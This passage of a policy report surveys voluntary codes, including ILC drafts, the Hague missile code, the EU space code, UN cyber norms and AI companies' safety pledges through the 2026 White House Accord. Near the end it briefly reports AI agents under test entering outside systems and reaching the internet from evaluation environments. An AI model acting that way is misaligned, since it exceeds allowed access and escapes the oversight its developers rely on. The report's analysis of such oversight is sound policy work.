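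Governments also began trying to change the Commission's text, which Britain and the United States fear would happen to the articles on State responsibility. Some proposed adding crimes, including forced marriage, the slave trade, starvation and gender apartheid. Others wanted to narrow the definition that states had agreed for the International Criminal Court in 1998, or to rank the countries entitled to prosecute a suspect. Russia wanted the treaty to affirm the immunity of state officials. Germany and Liechtenstein supported the treaty but seemed reluctant to change the draft or add crimes to it. If the conference succeeds, it will show that governments can negotiate over a Commission text without ruining it.

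### The draft on disasters

At the same time, the Assembly also stopped deferring the Commission's 2016 articles on protecting people in disasters. Under these articles, a state hit by an earthquake or flood must seek outside help if the disaster clearly exceeds its own capacity. Outsiders need the state's consent to help, but the state must not refuse arbitrarily. The Commission had recommended a convention, but for several years the Assembly had only taken note of the draft or postponed the decision.

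A working group of the Sixth Committee then examined the articles in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024 the Assembly decided, in resolution 79/128, to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2027. The main objection had concerned sovereignty, since some governments feared that foreigners would use a disaster as a pretext to intervene. The draft gave them a good deal of protection by requiring their consent, and the subject involved no accusations, which must have made agreement easier than on crimes against humanity.

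Here too a treaty can provide things that courts can't. Governments can agree in advance to give relief workers visas and let their equipment through customs, whereas a judge who cites the draft after a flood will be too late to help.

### Drafts still waiting

Several other Commission texts remain where the Assembly left them.

| Subject | Finished | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|---|
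| State responsibility | 2001 | Take note, and consider a convention later |
| Preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities | 2001 | A convention |
| Sharing the losses from such harm | 2006 | Endorse the principles in a resolution |
| Diplomatic protection (a state's claims on behalf of its citizens) | 2006 | A convention |
| Underground water shared between countries | 2008 | Take note, and consider a convention later |
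| Responsibility of international organizations | 2011 | Take note, and consider a convention later |
| Expulsion of foreigners | 2014 | Take note, and consider a convention later |

A clear recommendation for a convention has made little difference to the drafts on hazardous activities and diplomatic protection, which have both waited for about two decades. Britain and other governments have argued that the Assembly should decide on State responsibility before diplomatic protection because the two subjects overlap. This argument is stronger than the earlier one for tying the Draft Code of Offences to a definition of aggression, since a state that takes up its citizen's claim is invoking another state's responsibility. But it has similarly delayed a decision, and judges have again acted without waiting for the Assembly. In 2007, the International Court of Justice treated the draft's definition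 of diplomatic protection as customary law.

The Commission is also going ahead without a decision from the Assembly. It has added compensation for wrongful acts to its programme, so it will write more detailed guidance on a subject its articles already cover. Britain welcomed the new project in the same statement in which it opposed a convention.

The conference on crimes against humanity is on the provisional agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. The Assembly will not return to State responsibility until 2028, when the conference is due to begin. The conference will give opponents of a convention on State responsibility a recent example to cite if delegates weaken the rules in the Commission's draft, or give supporters one if delegates improve the draft.

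## Missile, space and cyber codes, from 2002

When the General Assembly waits for consensus, a few governments can hold up a draft for decades, so some sponsors of security codes have started elsewhere. In November 2002, 93 states met outside the United Nations to launch a code on ballistic missiles. The European Union took a similar approach with a code for outer space, but its plan collapsed at a meeting in New York in July 2015. A few weeks earlier, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, had agreed inside the UN on eleven norms for cyberspace.

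### The Hague missile code

In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who had the briefcase he could use to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

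Governments wrote the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation partly to prevent such mistakes and partly to slow the spread of missiles that can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their controls on missile exports, wrote the first draft. They worked on the text from 1999 to 2001, according to *Origins of the Code* (2022). European governments then took the project out of the group and hosted two wider meetings before the launch in The Hague.

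Maitre and Héau (2020) explain in *The HCoC* why the drafters settled for a non-binding text. The major powers relied on ballistic missiles to deliver their nuclear weapons, so they would not accept a ban. Most other states would have refused a treaty that let some countries keep missiles but denied them to others. States with missiles would also have opposed binding rules on security grounds. The drafters left out cruise missiles because armies used them regularly and many governments would not have shared information about them.

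Under the text in nonproliferation.eu's *Key documents about the HCoC* (2021), each subscriber promises to:

- notify the others before it launches a ballistic missile or a space rocket, giving the general type, the launch area, the direction and the planned time window;
- declare each year its missile and space-launch policies, and how many of each type it launched in the previous year;
- show "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction;
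- give no help to missile programmes in countries that may be acquiring such weapons in breach of their obligations.

The Code covers space rockets because they use much the same technology as missiles. Austria runs a restricted website where subscribers post their notices and declarations. Brockmann points out in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles* that the public cannot see them and that the Code has no procedure for verifying them.

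The two largest missile powers were slow to comply. Russia began sending launch notices in 2004 and stopped on 1 January 2008, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*. Russia complained that other subscribers were not sending theirs and had rejected its proposal to make the notices more optional. The United States had never sent one through the Code, though it had promised to start when the two countries opened a joint warning centre, which they never did. Both governments now send notices under the Code and under their 1988 bilateral agreement.

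Annual declarations have also become more common. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) reports that about a third of subscribers sent one in 2005 and more than two-thirds did a few years later. Much of the increase came from countries without missiles, which had been able to use a short "nil" form since 2004. The paper calls reporting by states with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory", but outsiders cannot check this. Its authors work for the Foundation for Strategic Research, a French institute that runs the EU's programme to promote the Code. The EU has paid for this work since 2008 and in December 2025 approved more than €1 million for another round, according to the *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026), a speech by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

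### The missile powers outside the Code

The Code had 145 subscribers in August 2026. China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea have not joined. In 2023 the subscribers included every European state and 79 per cent of African states, but only 3 of 15 in the Middle East. The Foundation for Strategic Research's *HCoC Newsletter* (2026) reports that 172 states voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting the Code in 2024, so at least 27 of them supported a code they had not joined.

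India subscribed to the Code in June 2016, the same month it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. It had wanted to join that export-control group for years, and subscribing helped its case. China has had no comparable reason to subscribe.

In July 2026 China test-fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific, which came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. China warned several countries, but the US State Department complained that the notice arrived only hours beforehand and gave few details. On 11 August, 41 states called for advance notice of long-range missile and space launches and presented the Hague Code as "one such mechanism" (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). They asked for at least 24 hours' notice, although the Code itself sets no deadline. China's ambassador called the statement political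 and said that neither the Code nor China's own earlier notices obliged China to send more (nonproliferation.eu, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026).

China notifies Russia of launches under an agreement the two countries made in 2009 and renewed in 2020. It therefore seems willing to share this information with a partner it has chosen, while refusing to commit to sharing it with 145 states.

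It is much harder to show that the Code has slowed the spread of missiles. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, at least 27 states had ballistic missiles in 2022, compared with 34 in 2002, but they had deployed more types. Export controls, sanctions and the scrapping of old Soviet missiles could by themselves explain the fall in the number of states. In *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*, a speech she gave as the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026) noted that no treaty limits the spread or use of missiles.

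Russia, a subscriber, has fired ballistic missiles at Ukraine since 2022, including some supplied by North Korea. The Code does not forbid using missiles in war, but Brockmann cites signs that Russia may have repaid North Korea and Iran with help on missile and space-launch technology. If so, Russia has probably broken its promise not to assist such programmes. Subscribers decide everything by consensus, and in 2022 and 2023 at least one of them, believed to be Russia, prevented the annual meeting from issuing any public statement. They agreed on a press release in May 2026.

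### The space code in New York

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile and left more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The EU proposed a space code that year and in December 2008 published a draft that its own members had written. It then consulted other governments, including at open meetings in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg in 2013 and 2014.

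The draft was voluntary. Subscribing states would limit debris, share information about their space activities, and avoid damaging or destroying objects in space except to protect human life or health, to reduce debris, or in self-defence.

The EU invited governments to "multilateral negotiations" on the draft at UN headquarters in New York from 27 to 31 July 2015, and 109 states attended. The Space Review's *The International Code of Conduct*, an essay by an opponent of the code, recounts two objections. Delegates pointed out that the UN had given nobody a mandate to negotiate, so the EU could not treat the meeting as a UN negotiation just because it took place in a UN building. Several argued that if the General Assembly did grant a mandate, the EU could not stop other countries from proposing rival texts.

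The chairman, the Italian law professor Sergio Marchisio, changed the programme at the start of the week. Delegates would now discuss both the draft and the process "in a non-negotiating mode" (Marchisio's summary, in *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, 2015).

Michael Krepon, an American arms-control specialist who supported the code, wrote in *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) that Russia and China led the resistance. He said they had support from the other BRICS countries (Brazil, India and South Africa) and from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states. These governments complained that the EU had not included them in the drafting, and Krepon thought they were "exactly right". He said the EU had drafted the code itself because it feared that a UN body working by consensus would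 never finish.

Delegates agreed that a code should be voluntary and would be useful. Many wanted it to offer help with space technology as a reason to join. Russia, China and some non-aligned states feared that mentioning self-defence would give states a way to justify weapons in space. Krepon replied that the UN Charter already gives every state the right to self-defence, and that the risk of retaliation had helped to protect satellites during the Cold War.

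Krepon's point about the Charter is legally strong, since leaving the clause out of a voluntary code would not remove the right. But once the clause was in the draft, the United States could hardly agree to delete it without seeming to accept a limit on the right. Opponents of the clause thought that keeping it meant endorsing military action in space. The negotiators of the UN code for multinationals had faced a similar problem with references to international law.

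The delegates then discussed where real negotiations might take place.

| Forum | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament | Some of its past treaties have covered civil activities | 65 members, long deadlocked, and used to negotiating binding treaties |
| Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space | Technical and legal experts, and nearly all the states active in space | Restricted membership, and a focus on civil uses |
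| General Assembly | Every UN member takes part, and it can consider civil and military questions together | Krepon expected talks by consensus to take a very long time |
| Separate talks among willing states | They could go ahead without waiting for everyone | Many delegations insisted on a UN mandate |

Marchisio concluded that negotiations under a General Assembly mandate had the most support, but the delegates did not formally agree to his conclusion. In August, EU envoy Jacek Bylica said that the code was already overdue and that political or procedural considerations must not hold it "hostage" (Farnsworth, *No End in Sight for Space Code*). The EU set no date for another attempt.

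### Bad procedure or unwelcome content?

The EU made it easy for governments to object to the procedure. It had spent years on a text before inviting most of the world to negotiate, and then called the meeting a negotiation even though it had no mandate for one. Brazil and South Africa had no anti-satellite weapons to protect, so their complaint about the drafting was probably sincere.

But procedure does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The governments that demanded a General Assembly mandate could have asked the Assembly for one that autumn, yet no mandate to negotiate the code followed. Russia and China preferred their own draft treaty, which would have banned placing weapons in space but not testing ground-launched anti-satellite missiles like the one China had used in 2007. Krepon thought their objections did not need to be persuasive because the purpose was delay.

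The code also had opponents in the United States, who cared little whether the drafting had been inclusive. The Space Review argued that the code duplicated American rules on debris and could oblige the US military to share sensitive tracking data. It also warned that a president could apply the code through regulations without asking Congress, and that other states might claim to have relied on American promises. The worry about regulations was realistic, but the idea that states could enforce the promises seems far-fetched, because the draft explicitly said it was not legally binding.

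In January 2016 an American official, Mallory Stewart, publicly called the space code negotiations "unsuccessful". According to Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'* (2016), she blamed disagreement over basic terms, such as what counts as a space weapon or a peaceful use of space. A UN mandate would not have settled that disagreement, because it was about the code's content.

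### What governments rescued from the space code

Later UN talks are a better test, because they had the mandates the EU lacked. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space had been working on the safety of civil space activities since 2010, separately from the EU. In June 2019 it adopted 21 voluntary guidelines by consensus, under a South African working-group chairman. They cover subjects such as registering satellites, sharing orbital data and checking for possible collisions. The committee left out seven others on which its members could not agree, and it did not try to regulate anti-satellite weapons or self-defence. The General Assembly welcomed the guidelines that December. They overlap with much of the civil part of the EU's draft, though the committee would probably have produced them without it.

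Britain took up the military part. In December 2020 the UN General Assembly adopted its proposal to ask governments for their views on responsible behaviour in space, and a year later the Assembly created a working group open to every state. The group had the mandate and membership that critics had demanded in 2015, but its four sessions in 2022 and 2023 ended without an agreed report because Russia and a few other states would not accept one.

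The two results suggest that content was a bigger obstacle than procedure in 2015. Governments could agree on civil safety in a UN committee, but they did not agree on military conduct even with a proper mandate. The EU's bad procedure also mattered, because it gave Russia and China allies who might otherwise have supported at least some of the code.

One rule from the EU's draft has made more progress through pledges by individual states. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The following April the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9, and nearly forty have since made the promise. Russia, China and India, which have all carried out such tests, have not.

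No state is known to have carried out a test of this kind in the three years after the American pledge. That is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because states had carried out only four such tests between 2007 and 2021, and a three-year gap would not be unusual.

By 2024 the Assembly had approved two rival working groups on space security, one backed by Russia and the other by Britain and its partners. It merged them into a single group, which is to work until 2028. The group's first session devoted entirely to substantive issues was due in July 2026. Rebecca Jovin, who heads the Vienna office of the UN's disarmament department, told the Foundation for Strategic Research that she expected the group to discuss anti-satellite tests. The group may also borrow from the Hague Code, since UN expert groups in 2013 and 2024 recommended launch notices like those in the Code.

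### The eleven cyber norms

Russia first raised information security in the General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly later set up a series of small expert groups, each working by consensus. The 2015 group, whose 20 members included Russia, the United States, China, Britain, Brazil and Israel, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. On 23 December the Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, calling on all states to be guided by the group's report.

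Three of the norms tell states what not to do. They should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. They should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law. They should not attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. The other eight are mostly about cooperation and protection. For example, states should secure their own infrastructure, report software flaws responsibly and help a country whose infrastructure is under attack.

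The next expert group failed to agree on a report in June 2017. Western members wanted the report to say that the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Critics of the space code had raised a similar objection two years earlier.

In 2018 the Assembly created two rival bodies within weeks of each other. It approved Russia's proposal for a working group open to all states by 119 votes to 46, and a United States proposal for another expert group, with 25 members, by 138 to 12. At least 64 states must have voted for both. Russia's resolution also included its own reworded list of norms, so governments could easily have ended up with two versions of the norms.

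The open working group and the expert group both kept the 2015 norms, because they worked by consensus and the 2015 text was the only one everybody had already accepted. A government that wanted to change one norm would have invited others to change the rest. The open working group reaffirmed the norms in March 2021, and the expert group did the same in May and added advice on how to carry out each one. Later that year, Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both groups' reports.

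The norms also survived because they did not settle the argument over a treaty, so each side could support the 2015 text without giving up its position. Russia has continued to ask for a binding convention, while Western states say that governments should first apply existing law and the norms.

A second open working group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, met from 2021 to 2025. Its members again disagreed over what should replace it. France and its partners wanted a permanent programme to help states carry out the norms, while Russia wanted a body that could develop new binding rules. In July 2025 they agreed by consensus on a single permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. Its main features are:

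- a yearly meeting of all states to discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and technical help;
- one thematic group for specific cyber problems and another for helping countries build up their skills and defences;
- a review conference every five years;
- decisions by consensus.

The Global Mechanism cannot investigate an attack, name the state responsible or impose a penalty. It can discuss additional norms, but any state can block them. It also takes over a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a serious incident. The UN opened the directory in May 2024, and more than 100 states had joined by the time the negotiations ended.

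### Do states observe the norms?

On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Britain and the United States also blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and disabled hospitals, shipping terminals and factories around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. In May 2020 a cyberattack disrupted an Iranian port, and American newspapers attributed it to Israel, which also had an expert in the 2015 group.

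These cases are good evidence that some governments break the norm on critical infrastructure when they see an advantage in doing so, but they do not show how often governments hold back because of the norm. Researchers cannot count attacks that nobody launched, and states keep their operations secret. A rising number of recorded attacks may reflect better detection.

The wording makes a breach even harder to identify. The infrastructure norm applies only to conduct that already breaches international law, and governments disagree about what the law forbids in cyberspace. In 2024 the United States and several allies said that Chinese hackers had hidden in the networks of American energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt the companies' operations in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, it is debatable whether gaining access without causing damage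 breaks the norm.

Governments probably comply better with the cooperative norms, but much of what these norms require is in their own interest. Most governments would try to protect their power grids without a UN text, so the fact that they do is little evidence of the norms' effect. There is better evidence that the norms have influenced planning and diplomacy. The members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations subscribed to all eleven in principle in 2018 and have worked together on applying them. In 2022, after Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack on its government services, the United States cited the infrastructure norm in condemning Iran. Albania broke off diplomatic relations, and the United States imposed sanctions. Both could have done so without the norms, but the norms let them appeal to a rule that Iran, like every other UN member, had already accepted.

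### How much the forum mattered

| Text or talks | Who negotiated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Code, 2002 | An export-control group that included the United States and Russia, then wider meetings | 145 subscribers by 2026 |
| EU space code, 2008–2015 | EU members, who then consulted others | Never adopted |
| Cyber experts, 2015 | 20 governments, including the main rivals | Eleven norms, endorsed by the Assembly |
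| Cyber experts, 2017 | 25 governments, including the main rivals | No report |
| Space sustainability guidelines, 2019 | A UN committee working by consensus | 21 guidelines |
| Working group on responsible behaviour in space, 2022–2023 | All UN members, working by consensus | No report |

The forum alone does not explain these results. The cyber experts of 2015 and 2017 met in the same kind of group under the same rule, but only the 2015 group reached agreement. The 2017 group disagreed over self-defence and the law of war, and relations between Russia and the United States had also worsened by then.

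It is more useful to distinguish the codes by whether the main rivals helped to write them. Russia was in the export-control group that drafted the Hague Code, and it subscribed at the start. China was outside the group and has never subscribed. Russia, China and the United States all had experts in the 2015 cyber group. The EU asked Russia and China to accept a space code that neither had helped to draft. Brazil and India are exceptions. Brazil belonged to the export-control group but still hasn't subscribed to the Hague Code, while India subscribed although it wasn't a member when the group drafted the code.

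Working outside the UN lets sponsors finish a text without every government's consent, but it may only postpone the need for consensus. The Hague Code's subscribers gave one another a veto over all later decisions. They have discussed adding cruise missiles for years without agreeing, and one state's refusal kept two annual meetings from issuing a joint statement. The EU could have opened its space code to willing states after the New York talks, as Krepon urged. But without Russia and China, the code would not have covered two of the countries whose tests most worried its supporters, and debris from one test can threaten every state's satellites.

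A government finds it harder to disown a text that all UN members have endorsed. China could say in August 2026 that the Hague Code did not apply to it, but it cannot say that so easily about the cyber norms, which its own expert helped to write. When other governments accuse China or Russia of breaking those norms, the accused government usually denies carrying out the attack.

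## Safety pledges signed by AI developers, from 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models before releasing them. The companies made these promises themselves, whereas governments had written the missile, space and cyber codes for other governments. Many of the companies signed another pledge in Seoul in 2024, and some signed a third at the White House in September 2026. None of the three pledges states a penalty for breaking it.

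| Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Who checks | Consequence of a breach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report their limits | Nobody appointed | None stated | Never formally withdrawn |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if a model's risks exceed the company's own limits | Mainly the company itself | None stated | About a dozen frameworks published, several since revised |
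| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor that each company hires | None stated | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

### Eight promises to the White House

President Joe Biden announced the first pledge in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, when Congress was not close to passing a general law on AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

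The companies made eight commitments. They would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model. They would make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish each model's capabilities and limits. They would also study AI's risks to society and build AI for problems such as disease and climate change.

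The July signatories applied these duties only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", meaning the best models then available, such as GPT-4. A company that never caught up with the leaders could have signed without having to do anything. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most powerful model, as Jennifer Wang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). All the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

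Nobody has formally ended the pledge, but the administration that asked for it left office in January 2025, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden. A few weeks later, Anthropic removed a description of the commitments from its website. After the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the change, Anthropic said publicly that it still stood by the commitments.

### Seoul and the frontier safety frameworks

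In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Some came from outside the United States and Europe, including Zhipu of China, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

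A frontier safety framework is a company's statement of the capability levels at which it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023, and other companies copied its general method:

1. The company names the severe harms it is worried about, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. For each harm it describes a capability threshold, for example a model that could substantially help a person with basic scientific training to make such a weapon.
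3. It tests its models for that capability at set times. The testers should try hard to get the model to perform, because a half-hearted test will underestimate it.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and better protection of the weights.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

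*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares these documents. It lists the conditions for halting deployment separately from those for halting development. This matters because a company that keeps a dangerous model off the market can still train it and use it internally, and the model could still be stolen. METR also found plans for internal and external oversight and for updating the policies.

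At Seoul the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, writes the tests and decides whether a model has passed them. Governments have similar discretion under the Hague missile code, where each subscriber judges what "maximum possible restraint" means.

Several companies missed the Paris deadline. xAI brought only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models, and promised a final version within three months. It published the final version in August, about three months late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for about thirty governments, counted twelve companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025.

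A dispute over a Google model shows how hard it is to prove a breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. The signatories had promised transparency without agreeing on when a report was due, so both sides could cite the same text. The delay clearly went against the spirit of that text, because people were using the model before they could read how Google had tested it.

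### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to check the 2023 pledge. They turned its eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

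A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, and companies have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other subject. Wang and colleagues argue that companies which make public promises should also publish evidence that outsiders can verify. This seems fair for most of the commitments. Even on security, a company could name the standard it follows without describing its defences. The average score is harder to interpret, because signatories such as Palantir and Scale AI were not competing to build the most powerful models and probably had less to report.

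High scores don't show that the pledge changed anything either. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 and published a report on the results four months before it signed. Like the dairies that were clean before they joined the code, it could comply with part of the pledge without changing what it did.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, assessed what companies had promised rather than how they had behaved. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from the other frameworks on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent. Few of the companies had clearly stated the level of capability at which they would pause development, although this was one of the main things they had promised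 at Seoul.

AI developers were likely to get low marks with this method, because they lack the decades of records that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of many failures. But a company can write down the missing pause thresholds without such records, even if it has to guess the right levels.

The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. Its reviewers use public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people. Readers may discount the grades because the institute wants the companies to slow down, but the evidence behind them is public and can be checked.

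These studies all rely on what companies choose to reveal. None of them can show whether a company's engineers ran the tests its framework requires, or what managers did when a result was inconvenient. An outsider would need access to the company's records and staff to find out.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy on pausing

A company can rewrite its own safety framework if its managers and board agree, whereas a state needs the other parties' consent to change a treaty. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it would announce the change and still aim to be more careful than the rival.

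Anthropic had gone further in its 2023 policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not first put the necessary safeguards in place, regardless of what its competitors did. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its third level of safeguards to a released model, the company narrowed that level's security requirements so that they no longer covered some sophisticated insiders. Critics objected that Anthropic was easing the standard just as it began to apply.

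The revision of 24 February 2026 went much further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

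Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without help from governments.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, accepted some of the reasoning and welcomed the new reporting. But he worried that without the fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually and never reach a point that forced anyone to stop.

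Kaplan is describing the free-rider problem that the paint makers faced. A lone pause may also achieve little if rivals build the same model a few months later. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it could promise to pause without giving up anything soon. The promise had since become harder to keep because its models were approaching the capabilities that the policy covered. Downs and his colleagues would have expected a company that nobody could punish to drop the promise at about this point.

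Changing the policy openly had some merit. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and ignored it when the time came, governments might have relied on a pause that was never going to happen. Still, a reader of the remaining frameworks should now treat a promise to stop as a statement of the company's current intentions, which it can change before it has to give anything up.

### Slowing down together

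If one company's pause is of little use, the companies could agree to slow down together. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both suggesting that the industry might benefit from slowing or pausing development, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An expert quoted in the newsletter thought the companies had good reasons to raise the alarm, but pointed out that they profit from advertising how powerful their models are. He wanted the government to be able to test the models itself. By early August the chief executive of Google DeepMind had called for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

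Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed proposal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps:

- outside evaluators would work inside each company;
- companies would coordinate the pace of development;
- governments would cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to anything. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards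 by 2027* (2026) that Trump supported continued development because he did not want China to take the lead.

The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's revision in February. The company had decided that it would not stop alone, and it was now asking others to slow down with it. But the two leading companies had promised only the step that each could take by itself. The step that addressed the free-rider problem was still only a suggestion.

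The endorsements also left practical questions open. Companies could limit the computing power they use in training, the use of AI to build better AI, or the release of new models, and each limit would hurt a different competitor most. Freezing everyone's position would benefit the leading company. Someone would have to decide when development could speed up again, and the companies would need a way to detect a rival training a large model in secret. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to hold back a product may also break competition law, a problem that worried oil companies when they considered copying the nuclear inspectors. The government could grant an exemption, but a president who opposed slowing down was unlikely to ask for one.

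### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred term for AI. Over the preceding summer, several companies had disclosed that AI agents under test had entered outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

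*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a single unnamed source who said Zuckerberg had started thinking about such a pledge at a state dinner the week before. If the source is right, one of the executives least interested in a slowdown helped shape the agreement. That would be consistent with its four promises, none of which limits how fast anyone develops AI.

The text takes up one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. The companies promise four "layers of controls and audits":

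1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
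3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Zuckerberg overstated the support for these commitments when he said that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made them. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing.

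The third layer is the main advance on the pledges of 2023 and 2024. An auditor with access to a company's records could determine whether the company does what it has promised, which Wang and the other researchers could not do. The auditor would have to examine internal tests as well as finished products, because the models in Anthropic's reported incidents had reached the internet from evaluation environments.

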